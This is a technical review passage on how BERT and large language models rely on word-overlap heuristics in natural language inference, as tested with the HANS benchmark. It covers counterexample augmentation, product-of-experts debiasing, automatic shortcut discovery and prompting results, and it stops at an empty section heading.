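BERT hardly improved on other constructions. It rejected 7% of the invalid hypotheses with reduced relatives ("The senators paid in the office danced") and 10% of those with NP/S sentences ("The managers heard the secretary resigned"). Its accuracy on valid passives fell from 100% to 0% when the added data included invalid passives but not valid ones. McCoy and colleagues think BERT had learned to answer "non-entailment" for every passive premise. When the added data included valid passives but not invalid ones, BERT accepted every invalid passive.

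The other models trained on the same added pairs, so their results can be compared with BERT's. Like BERT, ESIM and SPINN rejected every subject-object swap when the added data contained no swaps. But on relative clauses on the subject, ESIM scored 4% and SPINN 0%. Over all thirty withheld subcases, the average gap was 28 points for BERT, 6 for ESIM, −2 for SPINN and −18 for DA. BERT therefore started with something the other models lacked, as the Missed Connection Hypothesis predicts. Pretraining is the likely source, although BERT also has a different design. Each figure comes from a single trained model, and scores varied considerably across the hundred BERT runs, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

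### Transfer to comparatives

McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on the comparisons by Dasgupta and colleagues. After BERT was trained on all thirty subcases, its accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. McCoy and colleagues suspect that length matters because most HANS sentences are short.

Even the improvement on short sentences doesn't require much grammar, because a model could get all of these pairs right by accepting exact repetitions of the premise and rejecting every rearrangement.

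### Swapping subjects and objects in MNLI sentences

Min and colleagues (2020) used far fewer examples, which they made from MNLI sentences so that the vocabulary and structure would differ from those of HANS.

1. Search the parses released with MNLI for sentences with a subject and one object, both of them full noun phrases instead of pronouns, and a main verb other than "be" or "have".
2. Exchange the subject and the object, and adjust the verb if the new subject needs a different form.
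3. Use the original sentence as the premise and the swapped one as the hypothesis, with the label "neutral".

One added example pairs the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Some of the generated sentences are odd, such as "A lot of noise made the carriage", and a few labels are wrong because swapping the subject and object of a verb like "meet" doesn't change the meaning. Despite these problems, accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%.

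Min and colleagues made sets of 101, 405 and 1,215 pairs, the largest of which is 0.3% of the size of the MNLI training set. They trained BERT 15 times with each set added to MNLI and compared the averages with those of the hundred BERT models trained on MNLI alone.

| Added pairs | Subject-object swaps rejected | All invalid lexical overlap hypotheses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 28% |
| 101 | 53% | 46% |
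| 405 | 100% | 71% |
| 1,215 | 100% | 73% |

This rise from 28% to 73% matches the one for short comparatives only by coincidence. The figures here are averages over many runs and five HANS constructions, and the added data contained only one kind of example.

About 400 examples were enough to teach BERT to reject inferences that swap the subject and object, and tripling that number made little difference. This fits the Missed Connection Hypothesis, since a model that had to learn about subjects and objects from scratch would probably need more examples. The results from the hundred BERT models also fit the hypothesis, because the best model rejected 66% of swaps without any added examples.

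### Why other added examples helped less

Min and colleagues tried several variations, with five runs for each. In one, they kept the original MNLI premise, such as "There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection", and swapped the subject and object of the hypothesis, giving "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". BERT rejected 44% of the invalid lexical overlap hypotheses when 1,215 such pairs were added to its training data, and only 7% when 101 were added. A likely reason for these low rates is that the hypothesis often contains a word missing from the premise, here "contain", so many of the pairs don't contradict the heuristic.

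One control shuffled the words of both sentences and assigned a random label. This should have helped if BERT only needed to learn that scrambled words allow no reliable inference. With the largest set, BERT rejected 35%, which is not clearly better than 28% because scores vary widely between runs. The control doesn't rule out every simple explanation. A better test would keep the premise intact, shuffle only the hypothesis and always label the pair neutral.

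Training on active sentences turned into passives helped little, even on the passives in HANS. BERT rejected 1% of the invalid inferences from passives after this training, compared with 13% after training on the swaps. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may have learned to consider word order only when a marker like "by" is present. The position of the passives may also matter. The training pairs had them in the hypothesis, where "by" is usually a word the premise lacks, while HANS has them in the premise.

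### Effects on constructions that were never added

The next table compares BERT before and after training with 1,215 swapped pairs. All the constructions are lexical overlap cases, and none appeared in the added data.

| Construction | Invalid rejected: before | Invalid rejected: after | Valid accepted: before | Valid accepted: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 41% | 89% | 100% | 86% |
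| Relative clause | 33% | 83% | 99% | 89% |
| Conjunction | 45% | 81% | 83% | 66% |
| Passive | 1% | 13% | 100% | 67% |

On the first three constructions, accuracy rose much more for invalid hypotheses than it fell for valid ones. Min and colleagues see this as support for the Missed Connection Hypothesis. In their view, the swaps led BERT to use abstract syntactic representations it already had.

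BERT may have learned partly to check word order, which is simpler than working out who did what. After the added training, it accepted 87% of the invalid passives but only 67% of the valid ones, so it did worse than if it had ignored the difference. The rule from the section on lexical overlap, which accepts only hypotheses that keep the premise's word order, makes the same mistake on passives. It also rejects the invalid hypotheses in the other three rows.

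Subsequence cases separate these two accounts because their hypotheses always keep the premise's word order. Accuracy on the invalid cases rose from 5% to 23%, and much of that gain came from NP/S sentences, where accuracy rose from 2% to 50%. A check of word order can't explain this increase. Some of it occurred because BERT rejected more hypotheses that match the beginning of the premise, as NP/S hypotheses do ("The managers heard the secretary"), even when they were valid. It rejected 21% of the valid ones that drop a prepositional phrase after the object and 29% of those that drop a relative clause, compared with 1% or less before. It rejected NP/S hypotheses more often than either, so some of the improvement is real.

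Accuracy rose only from 0% to 2% on reduced relatives and from 13% to 18% on the invalid constituent cases. The constituent result is weak evidence about how well BERT handles syntax, because training examples that swap a subject and an object give no information about the meaning of "if" or "said".

Min and colleagues favour the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis for passives and expect that BERT would need many more examples to learn them. BERT can learn them, since in the 2019 experiment it labelled both kinds of passive example correctly after training on 1,000 of each. But ESIM did too, so the result doesn't show whether BERT had already learned how passives work before that training.

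The lost accuracy on valid hypotheses also reduces the overall benefit of the swaps, which raised the score on all of HANS from 57% to 62%. A set of 405 pairs, mixing swaps and passives, reached 65%. It rejected fewer of the invalid lexical overlap hypotheses (64%) than the swaps alone, but accepted 92% of the valid ones, compared with 77% for the swaps. The gap between the shares of valid and invalid hypotheses accepted is larger for the mixture, at 56 points against 50. Min and colleagues, judging by the invalid hypotheses alone, call the swaps more effective.

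### Supplying the meaning directly

If BERT fails because it lacks information about who did what, adding that information to its input should help. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) tested this with AMRs, the meaning graphs mentioned earlier. An AMR labels the participants in each event by role. For "The scientist advised the judge", the graph has a node for the advising, with "scientist" attached as ARG0 (the one who advises) and "judge" as ARG1 (the one who receives the advice). Swapping the nouns in the sentence also swaps their labels.

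An automatic parser produced the graphs for MNLI and HANS, and BERT was fine-tuned ten times for each kind of input. The last two columns are approximations calculated from the accuracy and the share of "entailment" answers reported in the paper.

| Input | MNLI | HANS | Valid accepted | Invalid rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 84% | 52% | 97% | 7% |
| AMR only | 74% | 51% | 99% | 3% |
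| Text and AMR, both as text | 83% | 47% | 10% | 84% |
| Text, and AMR through a graph network | 84% | 49% | 12% | 86% |

Given only the graphs, BERT accepted almost every hypothesis. The paper suggests that the model may have learned a new version of the overlap heuristic, because the graphs of a premise and an invalid hypothesis still share most of their symbols. Given both text and graphs, BERT made the opposite error and rejected even the inference from "Clearly the bankers waited" to "The bankers waited". The combined models rejected valid hypotheses slightly more often than invalid ones.

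These results agree with the Missed Connection Hypothesis, since explicit roles didn't help when the training examples gave little reason to use them. But the roles may also have failed to help because BERT had no experience with AMRs from pretraining, or because the parser makes mistakes.

The large language model GPT-4o received the graphs in its prompt without further training. Its HANS accuracy rose from 82% to 87%, but its MNLI accuracy fell from 91% to 75%. It answered "no" more often on both tests. The paper attributes the better HANS score to the graphs exaggerating small differences between sentences.

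### More data of the usual kind

Adding data without counterexamples helps much less. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* trained a copy of Llama 2 on MNLI and used it to write 1.8 million similar pairs. About 92% of the pairs with full word overlap had the label "entailment", compared with 90% in the original data. Further training on samples of these pairs had no consistent effect on HANS. But when every entailed pair in the sample had full overlap and no other pair did, accuracy on the invalid lexical overlap cases fell towards zero.

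Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, had the language model Qwen2.5-7B rewrite MNLI pairs without changing their labels. The twelve rewriting instructions included ones to raise or lower word overlap, and a second model filtered out rewrites whose labels seemed wrong. After 12,000 extra training steps on rewrites from a pool of 50,000 pairs, BERT's HANS score rose from 59.0% to between 63.3% and 64.7%, depending on the training objective. BERT rejected at most 32% of the invalid hypotheses, up from 20%. Min and colleagues had raised that rejection rate from about 15% to 40% with 405 swapped pairs.

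At most 2.1% of Qwen's accepted rewrites were non-entailed pairs with full overlap, the kind of example BERT needed. Some of the improvement may also come from the extra training, since *When Does Meaning Backfire?* reports that fine-tuning for more than ten epochs raises HANS scores even without new data.

Alavi also tried to identify the shortcuts automatically, using a language model to list the differences between pairs that were difficult for BERT and pairs that BERT labelled correctly and confidently. The language model proposed differences in style and complexity but never word overlap. According to Alavi, this was because neither the model's analysis of the pairs nor the accompanying word counts captured how a premise relates to its hypothesis.

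## Training methods that discount word overlap

Min and colleagues changed BERT's behaviour by adding training pairs that contradict the heuristics. Other methods keep the MNLI training set unchanged but modify the loss, so that pairs contribute little to training when word overlap alone predicts the correct label. One of these methods, product of experts, combines the main model's predictions during training with those of a deliberately weak model that has already learned to rely on word overlap.

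### How a product of experts works

1. Choose features that capture the shortcut, such as the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. Train a bias-only model to predict the MNLI label from these features alone, then freeze its weights.
2. For each training pair, let the bias-only model give every label *k* a probability *b*(*k*), and let the main model, which receives both sentences in full, give it a probability *m*(*k*).
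3. Multiply the two and renormalise, so that the results sum to one: *p*(*k*) = *b*(*k*)*m*(*k*) / Σⱼ *b*(*j*)*m*(*j*).
4. Compute the loss −ln *p*(*y*), where *y* is the correct label, and adjust only the main model's weights to reduce it.
5. After training, discard the bias-only model. The main model labels new pairs on its own.

For example, suppose there are two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and a premise and hypothesis with full word overlap. The bias-only model gives entailment a probability of 0.9, and the main model gives each label 0.5. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for entailment and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for non-entailment. Dividing both products by their sum gives combined probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

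| Pair | Loss with the bias-only model | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting (entailment is correct) | −ln 0.9 = 0.11 | −ln 0.5 = 0.69 |
| Contradicting (non-entailment is correct) | −ln 0.1 = 2.30 | −ln 0.5 = 0.69 |

Training raises the main model's score for the correct label in proportion to one minus that label's combined probability. This difference is 0.1 for the supporting pair and 0.9 for the contradicting pair. Without the bias-only model, it would be 0.5 for both.

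MNLI has about eight supporting pairs for every pair that contradicts the lexical overlap heuristic. With nine supporting pairs and one contradicting pair, which is close to that ratio, the average losses are:

| Main model's probability of entailment for all ten pairs | Ordinary training | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (undecided) | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 (follows the heuristic) | 0.33 | 0.45 |

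Learning the heuristic halves the loss in ordinary training but raises it in the product, because the bias-only model has already applied the heuristic and applying it twice gives the contradicting pair a very high loss. The main model can bring the loss below 0.33 only by distinguishing the contradicting pair from the other nine.

### Residual fitting in 2019

He and colleagues published an early version of this method under the name DRiFt (Debias by Residual Fitting). They add the two models' scores for each label before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Since *e*^(*s*+*t*) = *e*^*s* × *e*^*t*, this is the same as multiplying the probabilities and renormalising. The main model learns the residual, meaning whatever the bias-only scores leave unexplained. The loss splits into three terms:

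−ln *p*(*y*) = −ln *m*(*y*) + ln Σₖ *b*(*k*)*m*(*k*) − ln *b*(*y*).

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second grows when the main model gives high probability to the same labels as the bias-only model, and the third is constant because the bias-only model is frozen. If the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 1, the first two terms cancel and the main model learns nothing from the pair. If the bias-only model gives every label the same probability, training proceeds as usual.

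He and colleagues note that Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer took the same approach at the same time and also applied it to reading comprehension and to questions about images.

For NLI, He and colleagues tried three bias-only models, all of them limited classifiers described earlier. They reported an F1 score for each label. Because HANS has equal numbers of valid and invalid hypotheses in each group, the two F1 scores determine the accuracy on each kind of hypothesis. The HANS figures below are approximate accuracies calculated this way, with BERT as the main model.

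| Bias-only model receives | MNLI | Invalid rejected: lexical overlap | Invalid rejected: subsequence | Invalid rejected: constituent | Valid accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ordinary training) | 84.5% | 4% | 0% | 6% | 100% |
| The hypothesis only | 84.3% | 69% | 14% | 26% | 98% |
| All words, without their order | 82.1% | 66% | 18% | 26% | 94% |
| Overlap, negation and length features | 81.7% | 62% | 27% | 47% | 92% |

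The overlap features gave the best results on the subsequence and constituent cases, as expected if the method removes the shortcut that the bias-only model has learned. This explanation doesn't fit the lexical overlap cases, where the best bias-only model was the one that receives only the hypothesis and so cannot detect overlap with the premise.

Longer training and chance may also have contributed. He et al. trained BERT for eight passes through the data with DRiFt but only four without it, and Tu et al. found that longer training helps on non-entailed pairs with high overlap. Scores on the lexical overlap cases also varied by chance across the hundred ordinary BERT runs.

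A simpler method deletes every training pair that the bias-only model labels correctly and trains on the rest. When the bias-only model used the overlap features, this lowered BERT's MNLI accuracy to 51.7%. On the lexical overlap cases, BERT then rejected about 96% of the invalid hypotheses but accepted only about 5% of the valid ones. Deletion removes most of the entailed pairs with high overlap, so overlap becomes a sign of non-entailment in the remaining data. The product of experts keeps these pairs but reduces their influence.

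Changing the loss cannot give a model information that its design leaves out. The DA model, for example, ignores word order. With the overlap features, it accepted about 78% of the valid lexical overlap hypotheses and 81% of the invalid ones, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 72.2% to 58.8%.

The method also depends on knowing roughly where the shortcut is. He and colleagues added a label name to the start of each hypothesis in the Stanford corpus. In training, the label was correct for a chosen share of the pairs and random for the rest, and in the test it was always random. When the share was 90%, ordinary models lost about 20 points, while those trained with a hypothesis-only bias model lost at most about 5. The bias model had to find the added word itself, but the researchers had to suspect that the problem lay in the hypothesis to choose it as the input. He and colleagues acknowledge that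 their improvements rely largely on such prior knowledge.

### Shortcuts proposed by a language model

*UNMASK* automates the choice of features. GPT-4o reads small batches of MNLI pairs without their labels and proposes possible shortcuts, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. The method then runs statistical tests on 5,000 pairs and keeps features that are associated with a label in both the main sample and a held-out part. It selected ten features from 625 proposals.

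An association in the data doesn't prove that a trained model uses the feature. To test this, GPT-4o edits pairs so that the feature disappears and the correct label stays the same. If the model's probability for the associated label falls reliably, the feature counts as one the model exploits. Nine of the ten features passed for BERT, including three measures of overlap:

| Feature | Share of entailed pairs that have it | Share of pairs with it that are entailed | Fall in BERT's entailment probability after removal |
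|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | 88.5% | 39% | 15.0 points |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | 38.7% | 54% | 13.2 points |
| Jaccard similarity above 0.4 | 26.2% | 56% | 11.4 points |

The last column gives an upper limit for each feature, because the edits often remove several features at once. A reviewer also judged that 5 of 50 edited NLI pairs did not clearly keep their label.

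The discovery was not entirely independent, because GPT-4o was asked for patterns that compare the two sentences and given "set intersection for word overlap" as an example of a property to check. It may also have seen papers about HANS in its training data.

A shallow bias-only model then takes the features as input, and BERT trains with it in a product of experts. The next table gives the averages and standard deviations of three runs. The method in the third row also gives more weight to rare combinations of a feature and a label.

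| Training of BERT | Invalid rejected: lexical overlap | Invalid rejected: subsequence | Invalid rejected: constituent | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.5% ± 9.8 | 1.4% ± 1.2 | 5.3% ± 0.9 | 52.4% ± 1.7 |
| Product of experts | 54.3% ± 18.9 | 15.3% ± 2.7 | 29.0% ± 1.9 | 63.8% ± 4.1 |
| Product of experts, reweighted | 55.5% ± 18.5 | 19.3% ± 5.3 | 34.7% ± 0.9 | 65.0% ± 4.4 |

Both versions stayed within 1.2 points of ordinary training on MNLI. The overall scores imply that BERT accepted about 95% of valid hypotheses with the plain product, down from about 99%. This doesn't quite match the paper's statement that the share stayed above 97% for nearly every method.

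The gain on lexical overlap is large but imprecise. The average of 54.3% has a standard error of about 11 points, based on a standard deviation of 18.9 points over three runs. The ordinary runs also scored unusually low, at 9.5% compared with an average of 28% for the hundred earlier BERT models. *UNMASK* trains BERT in batches of 1,024 pairs for five passes, which gives about 1,900 weight updates, compared with about 36,800 in the standard recipe. Longer ordinary training might have produced a higher baseline score and therefore a smaller gain. Results varied much less on the subsequence and constituent cases, so the improvements there are more certain, though BERT still accepted most of the invalid hypotheses.

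RoBERTa had less room to improve. The product of experts raised the share of invalid hypotheses it rejected from 80.5% to 88.4% on lexical overlap, from 30.2% to 36.4% on subsequences and from 40.7% to 52.0% on constituents.

### Why the subsequence cases improve least

BERT improved least on the subsequence cases, both in *UNMASK* and with all three of He and colleagues' bias-only models. None of the features indicates whether the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, but that cannot fully explain the result, because the constituent cases improved more even though no feature indicates whether the hypothesis is a complete subtree of the premise's parse tree.

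A more likely reason is the number of counterexamples in the training set, because the product of experts can only strengthen evidence that is already there. McCoy and colleagues counted 189 contradicting pairs in MNLI that fit only the lexical overlap heuristic, 58 that fit the constituent heuristic and 14 that fit the subsequence heuristic but not the constituent one. The improvements in *UNMASK* follow the same order, at about 45, 24 and 14 points. BERT is also able to learn the subsequence constructions, since it learned all of them when McCoy and colleagues added a thousand examples of each to the training set.

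Three groups are too few to establish a link, and neither paper tests this explanation. Just Train Twice, another training method compared in *UNMASK*, complicates it. This method trains a first model normally, then gives extra weight to the pairs that model got wrong. With this method, BERT rejected 25.5% of the invalid subsequence hypotheses, more than with the product of experts. But its overall score of 58.2% implies that it accepted only about 85% of the valid ones, so part of the gain probably came from answering "entailment" less often.

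### Discovery that misses the relation between two sentences

The automatic search by Alavi, described in the previous section, never proposed word overlap. Statistics about single sentences cannot reveal it, as two ways of pairing the same four sentences show:

| | Premise | Hypothesis | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 3/3 |
| | The banker near the lawyer slept. | The lawyer slept. | 3/3 |
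| Set B | The doctor near the actor danced. | The lawyer slept. | 1/3 |
| | The banker near the lawyer slept. | The actor danced. | 1/3 |

Both sets contain the same premises and the same hypotheses, so every average computed from premises alone or hypotheses alone is identical, including sentence length, word frequency and any style score. Only a measure that uses each premise together with its own hypothesis can separate the sets. The code in *UNMASK* can do this because each expression takes both sentences as input.

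In Alavi's experiment, the search also did no better than using all twelve kinds of rewrite. BERT scored 64.7% on HANS when trained on all twelve, compared with 62.8% when trained on the kinds that the search selected.

Alavi's theory also describes a risk of removing one shortcut and leaving others. In a simplified linear model, each shortcut has a strength, and so does the genuine evidence. The model is right about an example if

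genuine evidence + shortcuts that favour the correct label − shortcuts that favour a wrong label > 0,

where the sums include only shortcuts that training has not removed. For example, "The doctors did not resign on Monday or Tuesday" entails "The doctors did not resign on Monday". Word overlap favours the correct label, but the negation in the hypothesis favours contradiction. If the genuine evidence and the overlap each have a strength of 1 and the negation has a strength of 1.5, the total is 0.5 and the model is right. Without the overlap shortcut, the total is −0.5 and the model is wrong.

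The theory also predicts that accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples never falls as training removes more shortcuts. Alavi confirmed both effects on photographs of birds. Removing the influence of the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only a watermark was misleading, but raised it from 66.5% to 93.4% on images where both the background and the watermark were misleading. These tests used edited images instead of a product of experts, so they show only that this trade-off is possible in NLI.

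### The opposite bias at low overlap

"Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", but the sentences share only the word "are". A model that treats overlap as a sign of entailment will tend to reject such a hypothesis. Rajaee and colleagues call this the reverse word-overlap bias. In their test on the Stanford corpus, BERT rejected nearly half of the valid hypotheses with the lowest overlap. They found that debiasing methods that worked well on HANS generally did little to correct the reverse bias.

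The product of experts should in principle help at both high and low overlap. The figures for the first feature in *UNMASK* imply that only about 16% of pairs with two or fewer shared words are entailed. A bias-only model using just that feature would give these pairs a 0.16 probability of entailment. If the main model is undecided among the three labels, the loss on an entailed pair is then −ln 0.16, or about 1.8, instead of the usual 1.1. The pair gains influence, but much less than the contradicting pair in the first example, where the loss rose from 0.69 to 2.30. This may be one reason the correction is weaker at low overlap, although Rajaee and colleagues' results don't establish the cause.

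### What a higher HANS score measures

HANS contains only pairs with full overlap, so its scores don't measure the bias at low overlap. At full overlap, the gains from debiasing partly reflect a better ability to distinguish valid from invalid hypotheses. When BERT was debiased with He and colleagues' overlap features, its acceptance rate was about 49 percentage points higher for valid than for invalid lexical overlap hypotheses, compared with 3 points after ordinary training. If debiasing had only made BERT answer "entailment" less often, that difference would have stayed near zero.

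A higher HANS score does not necessarily mean that a model relies less on overlap in general. *UNMASK* measures this reliance separately, by how much BERT's probabilities change when an edit removes one of the discovered features. The product of experts reduced the average change by 52%, with a standard deviation of 23 points between runs. Retraining only BERT's output layer, on a sample that balances features and labels, reduced it by 62% but did not improve the HANS score and lowered the MNLI score by 3.4 points. Retraining the whole network on the same kind of sample also reduced the change by 62%, but the HANS score was only 56.8%, compared with 63.8% for the product of experts.

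The improvement on HANS didn't carry over to the Stanford corpus. BERT scored 80.1% there after ordinary training on MNLI and 80.2% after training in a product of experts. Few pairs in that corpus contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, so even a model that didn't rely on it at all would score only slightly higher.

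## Large language models on the same test

With the training methods discussed so far, a model learns NLI from MNLI. A large language model, which has learned to predict the next word of a text, can attempt the task without this step, so its weights don't change. A researcher writes a prompt containing the premise, the hypothesis and a question, and the model continues it with an answer such as "yes" or "no". The prompt may also include a few solved examples, a method called in-context learning.

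Prompted models did better on HANS than the fine-tuned models of 2019, but unevenly. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 accepted 97% of the valid hypotheses and rejected 64% of the invalid ones, while BERT had rejected only 12% of the invalid ones in 2019. GPT-4 rejected 94% of the invalid lexical overlap hypotheses, but only about half of the invalid subsequence and constituent ones.

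### Where the errors can come from

Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, separate "instinctive" shortcuts, which a model brings from its training, from "acquired" ones, which it picks up from the examples in the prompt. On HANS, a wrong "entailment" could have several causes:

| Possible cause | How it could produce the error | How to check |
|---|---|---|
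| Earlier training | Sentences that share words may usually have agreed in the training text | Use a prompt without examples |
| Examples in the prompt | The examples may all fit the heuristic | Change the examples |
| Preference for an answer word | "Yes" or "True" may be likely whatever the question is | Change the answer words or move the cutoff |

Prompts with MNLI examples rarely include a pair that contradicts the lexical overlap heuristic, because the corpus has so few. McCoy and colleagues counted 261 among its 392,702 training pairs, so only about one in 190 prompts with eight random training pairs would include one.

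Moving the cutoff can correct a model's preference for one answer, but not its reliance on a heuristic, which makes it give valid and invalid pairs similar scores.

Song and colleagues list word overlap among the acquired shortcuts, which a model picks up from the examples in its prompt. Those examples can't be the whole explanation, because the models in later tests also accepted many invalid HANS hypotheses when the prompt contained no examples.

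### The first results, in 2022

The developers of Megatron-Turing NLG 530B, a language model with 530 billion weights, tested it on HANS alongside GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion.

| Solved examples in the prompt | GPT-2 | Megatron-Turing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 51.6% |
| One | 49.9% | 60.0% |
| Several | 49.8% | 73.2% |

Without examples, the larger model gave the two answer words, "True" and "False", a combined probability of only 70% on average. Two examples raised this to 100%. The examples also weakened the model's strong preference for one label.

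These examples came from HANS, so the developers normally excluded any from the subcase they were testing. When they dropped this restriction, accuracy rose substantially as they added examples. The model was then partly learning the templates from the prompt, much as BERT learned them from its training data when McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like pairs.

With 32 examples and a correction for its preferred label, Megatron-Turing had these average results over the five subcases in each group:

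| Heuristic | Valid accepted | Invalid rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 63.8% | 97.5% | 61.4 |
| Subsequence | 84.0% | 60.9% | 44.9 |
| Constituent | 76.1% | 70.3% | 46.4 |

Megatron-Turing rejected 95% of the invalid passives and accepted 75% of the valid ones. A model that only checked whether the hypothesis keeps the premise's word order would have got both kinds wrong, so it must have used more of the grammar. Its worst results on invalid hypotheses were 26% for NP/S sentences ("The managers heard the secretary resigned") and 47% for reduced relatives, both garden-path constructions. But it also accepted only 46% of the valid lexical overlap conjunctions, which people find easy, such as the inference from "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" to "The secretaries saw the actors".

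### Ten models in 2023

Mueller and colleagues gave each model eight solved examples from MNLI and then asked about a HANS pair in the form "Is it definitely true that The lawyer advised the actor?" They used 100 pairs for each combination of heuristic and label, 600 in total. A second version used chain-of-thought prompting, in which each example included a few sentences of grammatical analysis before the answer and the model had to write a similar analysis for the new pair.

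The table gives percentages of correct answers. "Direct" means the prompt without analysis. The gap is again the sum of the two accuracies minus 100.

| Model | Valid: direct | Valid: reasoning | Invalid: direct | Invalid: reasoning | Gap: direct | Gap: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 56 | 99 | 82 | 2 | 38 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 92 | 97 | 81 | 59 | 73 | 56 |
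| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 72 | 97 | 91 | 57 | 63 | 54 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 97 | 100 | 70 | 48 | 67 | 48 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82 | 8 | 39 | 9 | 21 | −83 |
| GPT-4 | 97 | 97 | 64 | 58 | 61 | 55 |
| PaLM | 98 | 99 | 60 | 55 | 58 | 54 |
| Flan-PaLM | 100 | 100 | 39 | 46 | 39 | 46 |
| Llama 2 | 94 | 98 | 68 | 51 | 62 | 49 |
| CodeLlama | 89 | 68 | 69 | 79 | 58 | 47 |

With direct answers, all ten models rejected at least 78% of the invalid lexical overlap hypotheses, but they rejected 27–86% of the invalid subsequence hypotheses and 3–88% of the invalid constituent ones. A model that followed the lexical overlap heuristic would fail on all three groups, because the heuristics are nested. GPT-4, PaLM and Llama 2 behaved more like a model that followed only the subsequence heuristic, which would fail on the subsequence and constituent cases. The subsequence cases also contain the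 garden-path sentences, so difficulty may account for part of the difference.

### Examples from MNLI can make a model accept more

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used 3,000 HANS pairs for each heuristic and compared prompts with and without examples. Each cell below shows GPT-3.5 Turbo's percentage accuracy on valid and invalid hypotheses, with the gap between them in brackets.

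| Examples in the prompt | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 / 83.8 (53.3) | 58.6 / 58.3 (16.9) | 67.5 / 40.2 (7.7) |
| Three from MNLI | 93.3 / 38.7 (32.0) | 91.3 / 23.3 (14.6) | 96.7 / 9.3 (6.0) |
| From the same group of HANS pairs | 86.3 / 90.3 (76.6) | 81.7 / 56.3 (38.0) | 82.3 / 35.0 (17.3) |

The MNLI examples made the model answer "entailment" much more often. On the subsequence and constituent cases, the model still told valid from invalid hypotheses about as well as before, so its accuracy on invalid hypotheses fell mostly because it accepted both kinds more readily. On the lexical overlap cases, it also became worse at telling them apart.

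The HANS figures don't support Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that the model does worse with examples, even ones from the matching test set, than with none. Given examples from that set, the model rejected slightly fewer of the invalid subsequence and constituent hypotheses but accepted many more of the valid ones. The gap between its acceptance rates for valid and invalid hypotheses grew in all three groups. These examples could also come from the same templates as the test pairs, so the improvement might not extend to new constructions.

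A model that strongly prefers one answer can appear to be using a heuristic. With three MNLI examples in its prompt, ChatGLM3-6B accepted every HANS hypothesis, valid or invalid. But it scored only 35.6% on a balanced sample of MNLI, where always answering "entailment" would score 33.3%, so it was probably giving that answer to nearly everything. The largest Llama 2 chat model also accepted almost all the HANS hypotheses but scored 57.8% on MNLI, so its errors depend more on the kind of sentence pair.

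### Does written-out reasoning help?

Mueller and colleagues found that reasoning generally increased reliance on the heuristics, while Yuan and colleagues found that reasoning notably reduced it. Both groups tested GPT-4, which accepted at least 91% of the valid hypotheses in every setting below. The numbers are the percentages of invalid hypotheses that GPT-4 rejected.

| Study | Prompt | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
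|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues | Eight examples, direct | 94 | 48 | 49 |
| | Eight examples, reasoning | 92 | 46 | 35 |
| Yuan and colleagues | No examples, direct | 100 | 73.5 | 80 |
| | No examples, reasoning | 100 | 61.3 | 94 |
| | Three examples, direct | 99.3 | 71.3 | 92 |
| | Three examples, reasoning | 100 | 66 | 88 |

Reasoning lowered GPT-4's accuracy on the invalid subsequence cases in both studies, though by only 2 points in the first. The results differ most clearly on the constituent cases, which may be due to the kind of reasoning each prompt elicits. The worked analyses in the 2023 prompt identify the subject, verb and object of each sentence, which helps with passives but leaves out the meaning of "if", "said" and "probably". The 2024 prompt without examples calls only for a step-by-step analysis, so the model can comment on any word that matters.

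The 2023 analyses might even encourage the heuristic. In one example, the answer "yes" comes right after the observation that "regulations" and "emissions" each have the same role in both sentences. In HANS, every hypothesis word has a match in the premise, so a model that imitates this style can list the matches and answer "yes" again. Neither study tested this explanation.

A mistake in a model's written reasoning can also mislead later steps. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the premise is "The doctors that believed the managers introduced the bankers", which means that the doctors introduced the bankers. The model's analysis first misstated this as some doctors believing *that* the managers introduced the bankers. It then treated that belief as a reason to accept that the managers had introduced the bankers, matching the constituent heuristic by accepting a clause under "believed"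 as true.

Some of the drops in the 2023 results are not evidence about heuristics. With reasoning, GPT-3's rejection rate for invalid hypotheses fell from 82% to 2%, but it accepted nearly every hypothesis, valid or not. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores of 8% and 9% are lower than a constant "yes" or "no" could produce, since either answer would be right on one of the two labels. Much of its output may have contained no usable answer. GPT-4's overall fall from 64% to 58% is small for a sample of 300 invalid pairs, where each percentage has a standard error of nearly 3 points.

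Yuan and colleagues also used another NLI model to score whether the steps in each explanation contradicted one another. By this measure, only 11.3% of GPT-4's explanations for the invalid lexical overlap cases were consistent, although all of its answers were right. A correct explanation for these cases has to restate the hypothesis and then give the reason it doesn't follow, which the scoring model might count as a contradiction. The score is therefore a poor measure of whether the reasoning was sound.

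### Code, instructions and size

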